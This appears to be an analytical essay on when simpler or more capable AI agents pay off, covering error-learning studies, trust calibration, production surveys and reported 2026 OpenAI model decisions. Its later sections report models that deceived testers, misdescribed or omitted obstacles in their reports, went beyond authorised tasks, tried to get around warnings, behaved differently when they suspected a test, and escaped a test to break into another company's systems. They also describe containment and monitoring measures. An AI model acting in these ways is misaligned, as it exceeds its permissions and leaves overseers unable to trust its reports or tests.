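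The break-even is proportional to the price of staff time, so at $10 a case the original figure doubles to $40. If the clerk has a fixed salary and would otherwise be idle, the handovers cost nothing extra and the simple agent is the better choice at any L. The original calculation also omits staff errors and the agents' running costs. If staff get 5% of the 200 cases wrong, they add ten errors, which raises the original break-even to $25. If instead the capable agent costs 20 cents more per request, the original break-even falls to $16.

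An agent with a lower success rate can also be cheaper when its failures follow a known pattern. Suppose another agent would get 80 of the 1,000 requests wrong, and those 80 are the month's only gift-card orders. If the retailer knows the agent fails on gift-card orders, it can send them to staff for $400. That agent succeeds 92% of the time, against the capable agent's 95%, but it is cheaper whenever an unnoticed error costs more than $8. If there are 160 gift-card orders and the agent fails on half of them, it is cheaper only when an unnoticed error costs more than $16.

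### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study how well people learn such patterns. Workers on a simulated assembly line decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's advice or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned four cents when Marvin was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. A worker should therefore accept only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right.

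The researchers chose the correct labels at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects on their own. They could do well only by learning when Marvin made mistakes. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, she had worked out that colour didn't matter, and from then on she made the best choice every time.

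The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game. Teams scored higher when all of Marvin's errors fit one combination of features, such as "red and square", than when they were split between two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

Randomness made the pattern much harder to learn. In some versions, Marvin was always right outside the error-prone group but wrong only 70% or 85% of the time within it. The share of workers making the best choice still rose towards 100%, although with the 70% rate there were more rounds in which fewer than half the workers trusted Marvin even though it was right. In another version, where Marvin was wrong 85% of the time within the group and 15% of the time outside it, the share stayed close to 50%.

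The payoffs may explain part of that result. Outside the error-prone group, accepting advice that was right 85% of the time earned an average of one cent, compared with four cents for perfect advice. Workers therefore had less to gain from learning the pattern, and a single 16-cent loss could easily discourage them.

Learning when an agent fails is probably harder in real work than in the game. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which may also have excluded people who tried and couldn't find the pattern. Marvin's users found out after every round whether they had chosen well, whereas a clerk who approves a false claim may never find out. Refund requests also have many more features than coloured shapes.

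Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to learn. This advice supports choosing a less capable agent only when its errors follow a simple pattern. Customers can easily learn that design A, the classifier with written rules, won't pay refunds of £50 or more. But learning which unusual phrases the classifier misreads may be as hard as learning when a large model makes mistakes.

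### When an update moves the errors

An update can make what a person has learned about where a system fails out of date. *Beyond Accuracy* also describes a 2019 companion study by the same researchers, which found that a more accurate update can lower a team's performance if it makes new errors where users had learned to trust the system. The researchers measure an update's *backward compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

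In an invented example with Marvin's payoffs, 20 of every 100 objects are small circles, Marvin gets only those wrong, and the worker knows it. She works out the answers for the 20 circles herself and accepts Marvin's other 80 answers, earning $3.20. An update then makes Marvin right about all the circles but wrong about ten large squares.

| Earnings per 100 objects | Marvin's accuracy | Worker's earnings |
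|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | $3.20 |
| After the update, with the worker's old habits | 90% | $1.20 |
| After the worker learns the new pattern | 90% | $3.60 |

If she keeps her old habits, she still computes the circles, though she no longer needs to, and accepts ten wrong answers. If she takes 50 objects to learn the new pattern, she loses $1 and needs another 250 objects to make it up through her higher earnings. If the update had fixed half of the circles and broken nothing, she would have kept earning $3.20 with her old habits.

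Developers can discourage such changes by penalising new errors during training. A company that rents its model usually can't do that, but it can run regression tests on its old cases. If the new failures have something in common, it can warn the clerk before the update goes live. The burden of relearning matters most when updates are frequent, as they are with rented language models. It is also a reason to prefer design A's written rules.

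### How people respond to errors in generative AI

Marvin gave yes-or-no advice, a much simpler task than a modern agent's work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear how far research on such systems applies to generative AI. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* still described research comparing patterns of AI errors as scarce.

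Anthis and colleagues tested 577 American adults with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The rules gave them a reason to bid the most they would pay.

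| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at the success rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, but the bids fell by only six cents while the value of the chance fell by 20. The last column is an imperfect standard, because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted that they could do it well. Even so, they seem to have distinguished too little between a tool that fails one time in ten and one that fails half the time.

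The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, participants' survey ratings of how well they expected AI to perform fell more after easy failures.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that bids differed so little because both patterns were about equally easy to notice. The experiment therefore can't show whether people prefer a tool with a learnable pattern of errors to one whose errors are scattered. The researchers recommend testing that next. The experiment also had no update partway through.

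### Trust that matches the record

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on industrial and aviation systems, is the best-known account of how far people should trust machines. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

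Trust can also be poorly matched to ability when it has low *resolution*, meaning that large differences in ability produce only small differences in trust, as the diagram bids seem to show. It has low *specificity* when people trust or distrust a whole system without distinguishing between its parts. A clerk with highly specific trust might accept an agent's reading of an order date but check its interpretation of a photograph.

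Several experiments in the review support the value of foreseeable failures. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. People also kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance, since they could work around it.

If staff distrust the capable agent's answers and redo 200 of its cases, that adds $1,000 to its cost, as much as all the simple agent's handovers. Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it, and that a poor start reduces trust even after the system improves. An agent that makes a few bizarre mistakes in its first week might therefore cost more than an estimate based on its error rate.

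Lee and See distinguish *trustworthy* automation, which performs well, from *trustable* automation, which people can understand well enough to trust appropriately. They suggest that "simpler, but less capable automation" may sometimes be the better choice, because people may rely on a more complex system at the wrong times. This resembles the argument for simpler agents, but they present it as a trade-off that needs investigation, not as a finding. They also advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust, so a simple agent that people trust too much would not meet that goal either.

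### Complacency

People may trust a steady system too much because it rarely gives them a reason to check it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on this problem in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks competing for their attention. According to Lee and See, people who only had to monitor automation caught almost all of its failures, but people with other work to do missed more of them when the automation was highly reliable. Researchers repeated the experiment with experienced pilots and with rarer faults, and got the same result.

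Lee and See also cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. The researchers had used a questionnaire to measure each person's tendency towards complacency. People who scored high for complacency caught 53.4% of the failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Both groups missed many failures, and the questionnaire was a poor guide to who would be careless.

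These detection rates would greatly change the cost of checking the capable agent. The table gives the value of L above which checking each of the agent's 1,000 outputs is worth $1 per output.

| Share of errors that checkers catch | Errors caught, out of 50 | Checking pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | $25 |
| 80% | 40 | $30 |
| 53.4% | 26.7 | about $42 |
| 18.7% | 9.35 | about $112 |

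The lower rows are only illustrations, because a clerk reading refund proposals may do better or worse than people monitoring a machine in a laboratory. But the problem could grow as agents improve. If each check takes a minute, the clerk will see an error about every 20 minutes when the agent errs once in 20 cases, and about every 17 hours when it errs once in 1,000. She will probably be paying much less attention in the second case.

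Simple agents carry a similar risk. Staff see the 200 difficult cases that the simple agent hands over and may conclude that it is careful with the rest. If it makes ten errors among the 800 requests it settles, staff see none of them and judge the agent only by the cases it handed over. A manager who has read design A's rules may also forget that a classifier decides which rule applies.

Doing some of the work by hand seems to help people notice when automation fails. In one flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants who spent ten minutes doing a task manually were substantially better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. A retailer could similarly have the clerk decide a few cases each day before she sees the agent's proposal. This would take longer than checking the proposal, but it would also give the retailer an independent decision to compare with the agent's.

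According to slides on NASA's website, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The presenters think showing people more of what the automation is doing can reduce those problems. For a refund agent, this could mean displaying the order record and photograph beside the proposal, so the clerk can judge the evidence without searching for it.

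### Reviewed work and final decisions

Knowing an agent's pattern of errors is most useful to someone who reviews its work before it takes effect. Suppose the clerk knows that 45 of the capable agent's 50 errors occur in a recognisable group of 150 requests. Checking only those requests costs $150, and fixing the 45 errors costs $225. The remaining five errors cost L each, so the total is $375 plus 5L. This is cheaper than using a simple agent that makes no errors if L is less than $125, and cheaper than perfect checking of every request if L is less than $175. A capable agent with learnable errors may therefore be the best choice for reviewed work.

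The time it takes to review an agent's work matters too. A clerk can compare a proposed refund with the amount paid in a few seconds, but checking a long investigation may take as long as doing it herself. If each check costs $5, reviewing all 1,000 outputs would cost as much as doing the work without an agent. An agent that takes the same steps in the same order each time could save money even if its answers are no better, because the clerk knows where to look in its record and can check it faster.

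When an agent's output is final, nobody can stop a particular mistake. Knowledge of the agent's errors is useful only earlier, when the retailer decides which requests the agent may handle and how much it may pay. The number of errors and the size of the worst one then matter more than how easily a clerk could spot them. Some decisions have to be final because there is no time for review. Lee and See recommend giving automation final authority in some time-critical situations.

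A learnable pattern can still help the retailer improve an agent whose decisions are final. If the retailer checks 100 random cases each month after the money has gone out, it will find about five of the capable agent's errors. If all five involve the same courier, it can send that courier's cases to staff from then on.

An agent's work can also become final in practice while a person still officially approves it. If the clerk accepts every proposal, her record looks the same whether the agent made no mistakes or she stopped reading. The retailer could find out by adding 50 deliberately wrong proposals to a month's queue and blocking their payment. If she catches 40, she probably catches between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of such errors. Her rate on ordinary work may be lower, since errors are less common there and she has less reason to stay alert. If she catches only ten, the retailer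 should set the agent's permissions as if nobody were checking.

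## What companies, laboratories and regulators have chosen

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues interviewed engineers between April and November 2025 about their companies' agents. Most of the companies had rented one of the strongest models they could get, then restricted what it could do. The researchers found much less testing than the argument for simpler agents would lead us to expect.

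### Who took part

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, of which 14 had agents in full use and six had agents in pilots (limited trials with real users). They began with large technology companies in their professional network, then widened the search. Their online survey drew 306 replies, 86 of them about agents in use or in pilots. Respondents could skip any question, so some results are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

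| Finding | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows a structured workflow | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| The agent uses a closed-source model | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team has no benchmark set | 15 of 20 | Interviews |
| The agent takes at most about ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% of 60 | Survey |
| The agent takes fewer than five | 47% of 60 | Survey |
| People check the agent's results | 74% of 31 | Survey |

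The researchers recruited through a Berkeley summit, an online course and social media, so the 60 systems are not a random sample. Even if they were, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The interview and survey results also differ in places. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own scaffolds, while 61% of survey respondents used a ready-made framework. Pan and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how engineers approach the problem, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

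The study also leaves out companies whose agents never reached real users. It showed that teams with working agents often keep them simple, but perhaps many teams with failed agents kept theirs simple too. In a plain-language conference summary, Pan and colleagues write that "the best agents are deliberately simple", although they didn't compare the results of simple and complex agents.

### Strong models under tight restrictions

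Ten of the 17 teams with closed-source models named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, or OpenAI's o3, which were among the strongest models at the time. Engineers typically tried the most powerful models available and kept the one that did the job best. They considered its running cost negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. Three other teams used open models, which a company can run on its own machines. Pan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to cost and to rules against sharing sensitive data, and don't mention predictability.

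The teams restricted the order of steps instead. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but it decides how to carry out each step. It has more freedom than design B, the refund workflow in which the model only drafts a decision, and less than design C, in which the model picks every step.

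Teams restricted permissions too. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Some agents can write code only in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and fixed rules check the code before it leaves. One team gives its agent the same access rights as the person using it. Many companies also release agents to their own staff first, because staff can spot a mistake before a customer sees it. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems.

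Only one interviewed team let its agent explore freely. The agent ran on an open model that the team had trained further for infrastructure maintenance, rather than on a rented frontier model, and it worked in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests. The team probably allowed this freedom because software can check this kind of work quickly.

Pan and colleagues conclude that "organizations deliberately trade capability for controllability". The engineers gave control and expert oversight as their reasons for using workflows, but they also limited the number of steps because problems were complex and long runs were slow. Many workflows copied a procedure that staff already followed. A company that automates an existing procedure may end up with fixed steps without comparing them with a freer design.

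Frequent human checks also cause these companies little trouble. About two-thirds of survey respondents who answered the question could wait minutes or longer for a result, so a short delay for approval made little difference. Stopping early can also catch errors before they accumulate. Pausing for approval is harder for a company whose agent talks to customers by telephone, and five of the 20 teams needed responses in real time.

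### Few test sets

Only five of the 20 teams had a benchmark set, a collection of tasks with known correct answers. The rest relied on customer or expert feedback, monitoring of the live system, and A/B tests, in which engineers give different users different versions and compare the results.

If testability were the main reason for choosing workflows, we would expect more companies to have built tests. Their engineers seem instead to have wanted agents whose results a person could check during normal work. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% used human checks, 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules.

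Benchmark sets are scarce for practical reasons. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data. Another builds a different version for every client, so no standard test would suit them all. The insurance team often learns about a mistake only when someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. A fixed order of steps solves none of these problems, because the difficulty is knowing whether an answer is right. The coding teams could check answers more easily, by compiling the program and running its tests.

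Some teams use a model to decide which responses need a person's attention. The model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The sample can reveal errors in responses the model scored highly, which would otherwise reach users unreviewed.

Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as ordinary software or human staff, so most could not say whether a simpler system would have done better. Of those who had made the comparison, 83% preferred the agent, but all of them had already decided to deploy one.

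### Old models kept in service

A newer model can make an existing system worse, because engineers write prompts, scaffolds and tests around one model's behavior and its replacement may behave differently. Pan and colleagues report that some teams therefore run old models alongside new ones, though the paper cites only one of its 20 cases as an example.

The engineers prefer the old model because they know it, not because it is less capable, so a team starting today would have no reason to choose it. The lack of benchmark sets probably makes the problem worse. Without one, a team has to learn from its users what the new model broke, instead of running both models overnight on, say, 500 labelled cases and comparing the results.

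The same concern discourages teams from training models further on their own data. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as the supplier sold them. Engineers said extra training takes a lot of work, and they may have to repeat it whenever the supplier releases a new version.

### Surveys of automated approval

In 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether they would let agents change live systems without human approval. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the proportion saying yes fell sharply between July and August.

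| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some changes on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people with the final say on buying AI | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's own tools for evaluating AI | 31% | 59% |

The first three rows cover only organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The 56% combines the 32% that already allowed such changes for specific low-risk cases with the 24% that were working towards allowing them, so it doesn't mean that most companies trusted agents with live systems.

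The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. The drop from July would be within ordinary sampling error only if the July survey had about 25 or fewer such respondents. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation if the July survey was anywhere near as large.

The bigger problem is that the two surveys, taken only a month apart, drew on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so they can't establish a trend. The August group had a higher share of people with the final say on buying AI, but this can't easily explain the fall, since those people had been more willing than average to drop human approval in July. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as industry or company size. The last row of the table makes that more likely, because it shows a tool's use nearly doubling in a month,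 and companies rarely adopt tools that fast.

VentureBeat also asked organisations that test AI before release whether a system had passed those tests and then failed in front of a customer during the past year. Sixty-one per cent said yes. This is the share of organisations with at least one such failure, not the share of releases that failed. A company that made 20 releases, each with an independent 4.6% chance of such a failure, would have a 61% chance of at least one. Such failures are a common experience, but Plumb gives no separate figures for simple and complex agents.

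Companies also seemed to expect people to stay involved. Asked which area of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents picked human review, 26% tools for monitoring live systems and 21% automated evaluation. The gap between human review and monitoring is too small to mean much.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

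The same model was better at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before it finishes a job. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it keep working when it meets obstacles.

People who favour capable agents count this persistence as a strength, but it can also lead an agent to take actions it shouldn't. If design C can't open the courier's tracking page, it could usefully search by order number, but it might also log in with a password it found in an old staff email, which it shouldn't do. Either action would let it continue with the customer's case, so training that rewards only finished cases would encourage both.

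OpenAI treated the model's deceptive behaviour as a fault it could correct. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the cause, keep the underlying model for later versions, and retrain it with rewards for the right behaviour.

### The cheaper model released a day later

The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model. OpenAI promoted it for its capability at a low price, not for its predictability. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises "near-Astra intelligence for a fifth of the price", at $2 per million input tokens instead of $10. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship already on sale, not with the model OpenAI had just shelved. The lower price doesn't show whether Sol is a smaller model.

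According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, OpenAI said Sol was more transparent about its limitations and more reliable at respecting users' intent and safety constraints than the previous version, GPT-6 Sol. The article also says, citing the news agency AFP, that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved "unpredictably" in testing. One day would have been far too short to develop Sol as a safer replacement.

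Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives some of OpenAI's test results.

| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in safety stress tests of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the three, had the best results on both tests. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that their stronger models broke fewer rules. The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but worse at staying within limits. A company therefore can't use a model's place in the range to predict how well it will follow instructions.

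OpenAI designed these tests to be hard, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get around a warning in almost a quarter of cases, so a warning can't replace a cap in the payment tool.

### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI's September decision delayed a more capable Astra by several weeks. On 26 October, the company published a safety document for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, listed as *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 17 November, it released new versions of Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, and had cut off their internet access.

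*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the safety document that OpenAI published with the two new models. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary could miss that it failed to open the courier's records, so a log written by ordinary code would be safer for her.

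GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, 300 clean runs may be weak evidence of how it will behave with the next 300 customers, and running 3,000 wouldn't help. thezvi interprets similar scores on these tests to mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects the tests to become more misleading over time, but the scores alone don't prove this.

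OpenAI now lets developers partly decide when an agent should stop and ask. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation if the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests instructing it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and continue, but to check before doing anything irreversible. A refund agent with those instructions might look up a second order without asking but check before sending money. The instructions make this behaviour more likely, but guaranteeing it requires code.

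According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company keeps its frontier models off the live internet during training and isolates them from the computers they run on. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It monitors every internal use that involves tools, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and from there to customers. OpenAI learned not to rely on isolation alone when its agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

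OpenAI keeps a capable model and restricts the environment it runs in, as the companies in the interviews do. Unlike them, OpenAI also refuses to release a model that doesn't behave well enough.

### Requirements for regulated work

Flight software is the clearest case where engineers need identical behaviour. Few refund desks or banks need anything so strict, but people often use "consistent" for several different requirements.

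| If a rule requires | The company needs |
|---|---|
| The same output whenever the input is the same | A model on hardware and software that the company controls |
| No changes after approval | A fixed version of the whole system, even if its output varies |
| An explanation of each decision | A complete log of what the agent saw and did |
| A person's approval | A reviewer with enough time and information to disagree |

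The requirement for identical output is the only one that clearly favors a small model, because a small model is cheaper to run on the company's own machines. A rented or large model can meet the requirement for a log. Even with its version frozen, a language model can give different answers to the same question.

In their IBM study of output drift, Khatchadourian and Franco recommended small models for all regulated financial work because larger ones didn't repeat their answers exactly. That would follow if financial rules required identical text, but current practice gives some reason to doubt that they do. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, about 30 of the 69 systems with a stated field (44%) were used in finance and banking. Most of the interviewed teams, across all fields, rented models whose output they couldn't make identical.

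That evidence is indirect. Some of the 30 systems may only search documents for staff, and nobody checked whether they complied with the law. The evidence suggests that finance has no general ban on varying output, but the rules for a specific decision, such as whether to grant a loan, could still be stricter. A bank would have to read those rules before choosing a model.

Exact repetition is also a poor substitute for an explanation. Suppose a customer asks why a bank refused her loan in March. If the bank ran the same model again in June and got the same refusal, she still wouldn't know which facts the bank had used or whether they were correct. She could find out from a log made in March, even if the model would now word its answer differently.

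The regulatory pressures that Pan and colleagues describe mostly concern data and access. Some companies run an open model themselves partly because of rules against sharing sensitive information. In five of the 20 cases, engineers removed functions or narrowed where they used the agent because they had trouble connecting it to older systems with their own security and compliance requirements. These requirements can leave a company with a less capable agent, but for reasons of confidentiality and security.

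Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. A ruling in his favor would affect which models reach the market and when, but companies would still have to decide how much freedom to give the models they could buy.
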